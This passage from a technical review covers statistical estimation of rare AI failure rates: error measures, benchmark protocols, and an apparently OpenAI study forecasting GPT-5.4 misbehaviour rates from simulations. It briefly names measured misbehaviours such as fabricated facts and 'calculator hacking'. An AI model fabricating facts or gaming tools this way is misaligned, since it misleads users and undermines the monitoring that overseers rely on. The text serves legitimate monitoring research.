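If the error rates remain uncertain, the developer can report a range for π instead of a single number. The developer can estimate limits for the TPR from the labelled data. If the detector catches 95% of obvious failures and 20% of subtle ones, its TPR on any mixture of the two lies between those figures. The table gives the resulting limits for π at 1,079.9 flags per million, before allowing for sampling error.

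| Assumptions | Lowest π, per million | Highest π, per million |
|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.20 to 0.95, FPR exactly 0.0010 | 84 | 402 |
| TPR exactly 0.80, FPR 0.0009 to 0.0012 | 0 | 225 |
| TPR 0.20 to 0.95, FPR 0.0009 to 0.0012 | 0 | 904 |
| TPR 0.20 to 0.95, reviewers confirm 80 flags | 84 | 400 |

A new kind of failure could have a TPR below 0.20, which would make all the upper limits too low. The audit of unflagged outputs gives a limit that does not depend on the TPR. If reviewers find no failures among 10,000 unflagged outputs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 300 missed failures per million. Adding the 80 confirmed failures raises the limit to about 380 per million.

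## Measuring and comparing quantifiers at low prevalence

Researchers compare quantifiers by running them on samples of known prevalence and scoring the errors. When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on which score they use and which prevalences they test. By two of the most common scores, the adjusted count in the standing example does worse than a quantifier that always reports zero.

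### Error measures

Absolute error is |π̂ − π|, where π̂ is the estimate and π the true prevalence.

Relative absolute error divides the error for each class by that class's true prevalence, then averages over the classes. With two classes it is

½ · [ |π̂ − π|/π + |π̂ − π|/(1 − π) ].

This is undefined when π is zero. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2021), which sets out the rules of a public competition for quantifiers, therefore adds a smoothing constant ε to every prevalence and rescales. In effect, this adds ε to each denominator. The paper sets ε to 1/(2N), equivalent to half an item in a sample of N.

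The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

π·log(π/π̂) + (1 − π)·log((1 − π)/(1 − π̂)).

Forman's 2005 experiments used the same quantity under the name normalised cross-entropy. It is infinite when the estimate is zero but failures exist, so it also needs smoothing. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* uses an ε of 10⁻⁸ and converts each divergence K to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula 2·exp(K)/(1 + exp(K)) − 1.

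Binomial negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the observed count would be if the estimate were right. For K failures among N outputs, it is

−[K·log π̂ + (N − K)·log(1 − π̂)] / N

per output. Its lowest possible value comes from an estimate of exactly K/N. Any other estimate scores higher by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between K/N and that estimate, so the two measures rank estimates identically if the smoothing is the same.

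The table scores three estimates of a true prevalence of 0.0001.

| Measure | Estimate 0 | Estimate 0.0001 | Estimate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Relative absolute error, ε for 1,000,000 outputs | 0.50 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Relative absolute error, ε for 10,000 outputs | 0.33 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Relative absolute error, ε for 250 outputs | 0.02 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 0.00082 | 0 | 0.00067 |
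| Kullback-Leibler divergence, ε for 1,000,000 outputs | 0.00043 | 0 | 0.00067 |
| Negative log-likelihood, with 0 replaced by half an output in a million | 0.00145 | 0.00102 | 0.00169 |

By absolute error all three estimates look excellent, since even the one that is ten times too high is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Relative absolute error separates them, but only if ε is well below π. With the constant that suits samples of 250, missing every failure costs 0.02. (The scores are half what a reader might expect because the measure also averages in the non-failures, whose relative error is almost nothing.)

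The Kullback-Leibler divergence ranks the two wrong estimates, zero and 0.001, differently depending on the smoothing constant ε, which has little to do with failures or detectors. The estimate of zero scores worse if ε is below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ and better if ε is above that.

### Which properties a measure should have

Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani chose their measures based on a 2020 study in which Sebastiani listed properties that an error measure should have and checked which measures have them. Sebastiani found absolute error and relative absolute error the most satisfactory. He rejected the Kullback-Leibler divergence, partly because it penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size differently and partly because a few outliers can dominate its average.

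Two of the properties on the list are incompatible, because a measure cannot penalize an error of a given size more when the class is rarer and also penalize it equally at every prevalence. Relative absolute error has the first property and absolute error has the second. A measure without the first property is close to useless when failures occur at a rate of one in 10,000.

Other researchers have kept likelihood-based measures. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* reports the normalised divergence alongside absolute error because the divergence heavily penalises a quantifier that nearly ignores the minority class. It does so at a prevalence of 1%, where an estimate of zero scores 0.064 and an estimate of 2% scores 0.0016, but at a prevalence of 0.01% an estimate of zero scores only 0.0004. Both measures therefore give very little weight to errors on rare failures once the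 scores are averaged with those from higher prevalences.

Penalizing overestimates and underestimates equally is also less suitable near zero than it might seem. If the true rate is 100 per million, estimates of 0 and 200 per million have the same relative absolute error. Most developers would consider the estimate of 0 a much worse mistake, because it implies that the problem doesn't exist. An estimate can also be too low by at most 100 per million but too high by any amount, so a quantifier that is biased towards zero can limit its error without having any better information about the true rate.

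### Which prevalences the tests cover

Researchers mostly generate test samples in one of two ways. In the first, the natural prevalence protocol, they draw samples at random from the test data, so each sample has roughly the same prevalence as the data. This is realistic, but it tests a quantifier at only one prevalence. At π = 0.0001, about 98% of samples of 250 would contain no failures.

Under the artificial prevalence protocol, the evaluator fixes a prevalence for each sample and then draws enough items from each class to match it. The prevalences come from a grid or a uniform random draw, so the samples range from almost no positives to almost all positives. Esuli and colleagues call this the standard protocol for evaluating quantifiers. It is a good test of whether a method handles large changes in prevalence.

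But a uniform draw puts only 1% of the samples below a prevalence of 1%, and only one in 10,000 below the prevalence in the standing example. Esuli and colleagues warn against drawing a random number for each class and rescaling the numbers to add up to 1, because this favours balanced samples. With two classes, this method would halve the share of samples below 1% prevalence.

Fixed grids do little better. Forman's 2005 grid began at 5%. The grid in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* follows a later protocol of Forman's and has 12 test prevalences: 0, 1%, 5%, 10% and then every ten points up to 90%. It has no point between 0 and 1%, the range that matters for monitoring rare failures.

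### The comparison of 24 methods

That study is the largest comparison of quantifiers so far. It tested 24 methods on 40 public datasets, with six training prevalences from 5% to 90%, the 12 test prevalences and four ways of dividing the data between training and test. For each combination it drew ten new pairs of training and test samples. Every method that needed a classifier used logistic regression and estimated the classifier's error rates by cross-validation on the training data.

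The table gives average results for two-class problems. Its errors are half the published figures because the study adds the absolute errors of both classes.

| Method | Mean error in prevalence (percentage points) | Mean normalised divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Median Sweep | 4.4 | 0.040 |
| Forman's mixture model | 4.5 | 0.047 |
| Max threshold | 4.9 | 0.037 |
| HDy (histograms of scores) | 5.4 | 0.039 |
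| Probabilistic adjusted count | 5.4 | 0.069 |
| HDx (histograms of input features) | 6.4 | 0.032 |
| Maximum likelihood by EM | 6.7 | 0.075 |
| Adjusted count, default threshold | 16.2 | 0.254 |
| Averaged probabilities | 24.1 | 0.177 |
| Classify and count | 26.5 | 0.300 |

No method was best on every dataset, and the ranking depends on the measure. Median Sweep has the lowest absolute error and HDx the lowest divergence. In rankings within each dataset, HDy, its relative DyS, Median Sweep and Forman's mixture model did best overall, with no statistically significant difference between them. On one dataset of nursery-school applications, the plain adjusted count had almost no error, while Median Sweep was off by three points on average.

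The comparison is good evidence that uncorrected counts fail after a change in prevalence. All methods became less accurate as the gap between training and test prevalence grew, and the accuracy of the uncorrected ones fell most. Going from enriched data that are half failures to a deployment with almost none would count as a major shift in the study, and Forman's mixture model did best in that category.

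It is much weaker evidence about which correction to use for rare failures. The smallest average error in the table, 4.4 points, is 440 times the prevalence in the standing example. Ten of the 12 test prevalences are 5% or more, so the averages mostly reflect errors on common classes. The samples are also small. The smallest dataset has 569 items, and a test set made from 30% of it would contain one or two positives at a prevalence of 1%. Even the largest dataset could supply at most about 12 positives at a prevalence of 0.01%.

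The ranking may even favor methods that do worse when failures are rare. An earlier version of the study attributed the good results of Max and Median Sweep to the large denominators they use in the correction. But in the normal-curve example with 100 failures per million, Max had nearly seven times the standard error of the best threshold.

The study also gives reason to doubt that a better classifier would solve the problem. Tuning the classifiers for accuracy did not consistently improve the two-class estimates, and it seemed to make several of the best methods worse, including Median Sweep and Max.

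### The LeQua competitions

LeQua 2022 gave every team the same set of Amazon product reviews. In the two-class task, teams estimated the share of positive reviews (four or five stars) in 5,000 test samples of 250 reviews each. They had 5,000 labelled reviews for training and another 1,000 samples with known prevalences for tuning. The organisers drew the test prevalences uniformly and ranked teams by mean relative absolute error. A second task asked for the shares of 28 product categories in samples of 1,000 reviews.

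Entries presented at the LeQua workshop included deep learning on whole samples, a regularised version of EM, better calibration of the classifier, and an early version of Continuous Sweep.

About 50 of the 5,000 two-class samples would have had fewer than 1% positive reviews, and about 50 more would have had fewer than 1% negative ones. If a quantifier's absolute error were the same at every prevalence, these 2% of samples would contribute about 29% of its total score. LeQua's ranking is therefore more sensitive to rare classes than a ranking by absolute error. But the rarest class that a sample of 250 can contain has a prevalence of 0.4%, which is 40 times π in the standing example.

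The 28-category task contains many more rare categories. The organisers draw the 28 shares uniformly from all possible combinations, so about 24% of the shares are below 1% and 2.7% are below 0.1%. Most categories are rare in most samples, as failures are in a deployment. But a share of 0.1% is only one review in the sample, so the task cannot be used to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

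A more serious limitation here is that all 5,000 test samples share one training set, so any error from the labelled data affects all of them. In the standing example, that would be nearly all the error. The organisers use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods sample by sample, to decide whether they differ significantly. With 5,000 test samples, a difference could be highly significant and still reverse with another set of labels. The tuning samples reduce this problem for LeQua's teams, but a developer with rare failures has no comparable samples.

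The second edition, LeQua 2024, had four tasks and included test sets that differed radically from the training data. In *Ensemble Learning to Quantify*, Donyavi, Li and Batista describe two methods they entered, both of which combine several models. Harder kinds of shift make the competition more realistic, but they do not by themselves make the classes rarer.

### OpenAI's scoring rules

Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour from simulated conversations in an OpenAI study. Because the rates ranged from about 1 to 320 per 100,000 responses, they chose measures for rare events. Their main descriptive measure, the symmetric multiplicative error, is the larger of the estimated and true rates divided by the smaller. Estimates of half and double the true rate both score 2.

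To avoid dividing by zero, they first apply Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the observed fraction K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1). As with the other relative measures, the result depends on the sample size. For 100 failures in a million outputs, an estimate of zero is off by a factor of 201 and an estimate of 1,000 per million by a factor of 10. For one failure in 10,000 outputs, the same two estimates are off by factors of 3 and 7. Jeffreys smoothing is more defensible than a fixed constant, because seeing no failures in a small sample is weaker evidence about the true rate.

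Williams and colleagues thought multiplicative error unsuited to statistical testing, so their preregistered tests used binomial negative log-likelihood. The main hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than simply reusing GPT-5.2's. The test worked as follows:

1. For each of the 20 categories, subtract the baseline's negative log-likelihood from the simulation's. A negative difference favours the simulation.
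2. Average the 20 differences.
3. Recompute the average for every way of flipping the signs of the differences, about a million in all. The p-value is the share of these averages that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real one.

The simulation failed this test. It scored better than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but the old rates scored slightly better on average (p = 0.66).

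Such an average can depend heavily on a single number. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and registered improved ones on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the production results. With those forecasts, the average favoured the simulation, though not significantly (p = 0.20). They then found that they had mistranscribed the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, registering 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error made the baseline much better in that category and reversed the sign of the overall average.

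One category can have this effect because the likelihood gives more weight to common behaviours. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts and by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The error for fabricated facts still adds about 40% more to the negative log-likelihood, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. An error by a factor of 3.5 for extremism adds only about a fortieth as much as the error for fabricated facts. Without fabricated facts, the average would favour the simulation. The test is therefore a weak measure of forecast accuracy for the rarest categories, which may matter most for safety.

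The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This split favours the simulation by construction, because the old rates are necessarily off by at least that factor in the first group and by less in the second.

A test of a second hypothesis compared the simulation's forecasts with forecasts based on OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation gave better forecasts in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the results.

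### A threshold for behaviours nobody has defined

Their third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above a detectable rate. To set that rate, the researchers assumed that there were at most ten new behaviours and that their audit would find any that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any behaviour that exceeded that rate, which allows a 0.5% chance for each of the ten.

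With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold is 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 occurrences on average and would contain fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. The audit found no new behaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The threshold is well below the prevalence of 10 per 100,000 in the standing example, so a sample of this size is large enough for quite rare failures. It would often miss rarer ones, because a behaviour at 1 per 100,000 would reach ten occurrences only about 17% of the time.

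However, the calculation accounts only for sampling, not missed detections. If the audit recognised each occurrence half the time and still needed to recognise ten, the threshold would double to about 5.7 per 100,000. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is one retrospective success, in which it found calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common.

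### A test for rare failures

None of these designs shows how well a quantifier estimates a true rate near one in 10,000. The academic benchmarks rarely go below 1%, and OpenAI's study compares rates from the same graders without knowing the true ones. A suitable test would need:

- prevalences spaced by ratio, such as 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 failures per million, plus zero;
- validation samples of a size that a developer could afford, for example 200 failures with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 non-failures;
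- a new validation sample for every trial, because reusing one would hide the largest source of error;
- at least 1,000 trials at each prevalence, which measures the coverage of a 95% interval to within about 1.4 percentage points.

Results should be reported separately for each prevalence and include the bias, the share of estimates that are exactly zero, and the coverage and width of the intervals. The next table gives some of these measures for the adjusted count, clipped at zero, in the standing example with 200 labelled failures and 10,000 labelled non-failures. Rates and errors are per million outputs.

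| True failures | Average estimate | Share of estimates at zero | Mean absolute error | Mean absolute error of always reporting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 48% | 160 | 0 |
| 10 | 165 | 47% | 165 | 10 |
| 100 | 215 | 39% | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 320 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% | 430 | 10,000 |

When fewer than about 250 outputs per million are failures, always reporting zero has a smaller mean absolute error and a smaller relative absolute error than the adjusted count. A benchmark should include this trivial method as a baseline, along with direct labelling of the same number of outputs. If a quantifier cannot beat both, the developer gains nothing by using it at that prevalence.

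Checking coverage alone would not reveal the problem, because the usual normal interval has about 93% coverage in each of the first four rows. But at a true rate of 10 or 100, the interval is so wide that we can conclude little more from it than that failures are uncommon.

Data for such a test is hard to find because a deployment sample of a million outputs needs a million correct labels, and few labelled datasets are that large. Resampling a smaller pool with replacement introduces another error. If the simulated deployment repeats the same 10,000 non-failures, its FPR is the detector's FPR on those 10,000, which differs by chance from the validation FPR. This difference raises the standard error from about 400 to about 560 per million, even though nothing is wrong with the quantifier.

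The researcher can avoid this for methods that use only flags by choosing a TPR and an FPR and simulating the counts directly. Testing methods that use scores requires a realistic score distribution for the highest-scoring non-failures, and a simulation has to assume the shape of that distribution.

Errors in real labels can also distort the benchmark. If reviewers have missed one failure in every 10,000 outputs labelled as harmless, a test set with a nominal prevalence of zero actually contains 100 failures per million, and a quantifier that estimated this rate correctly would be scored as wrong.
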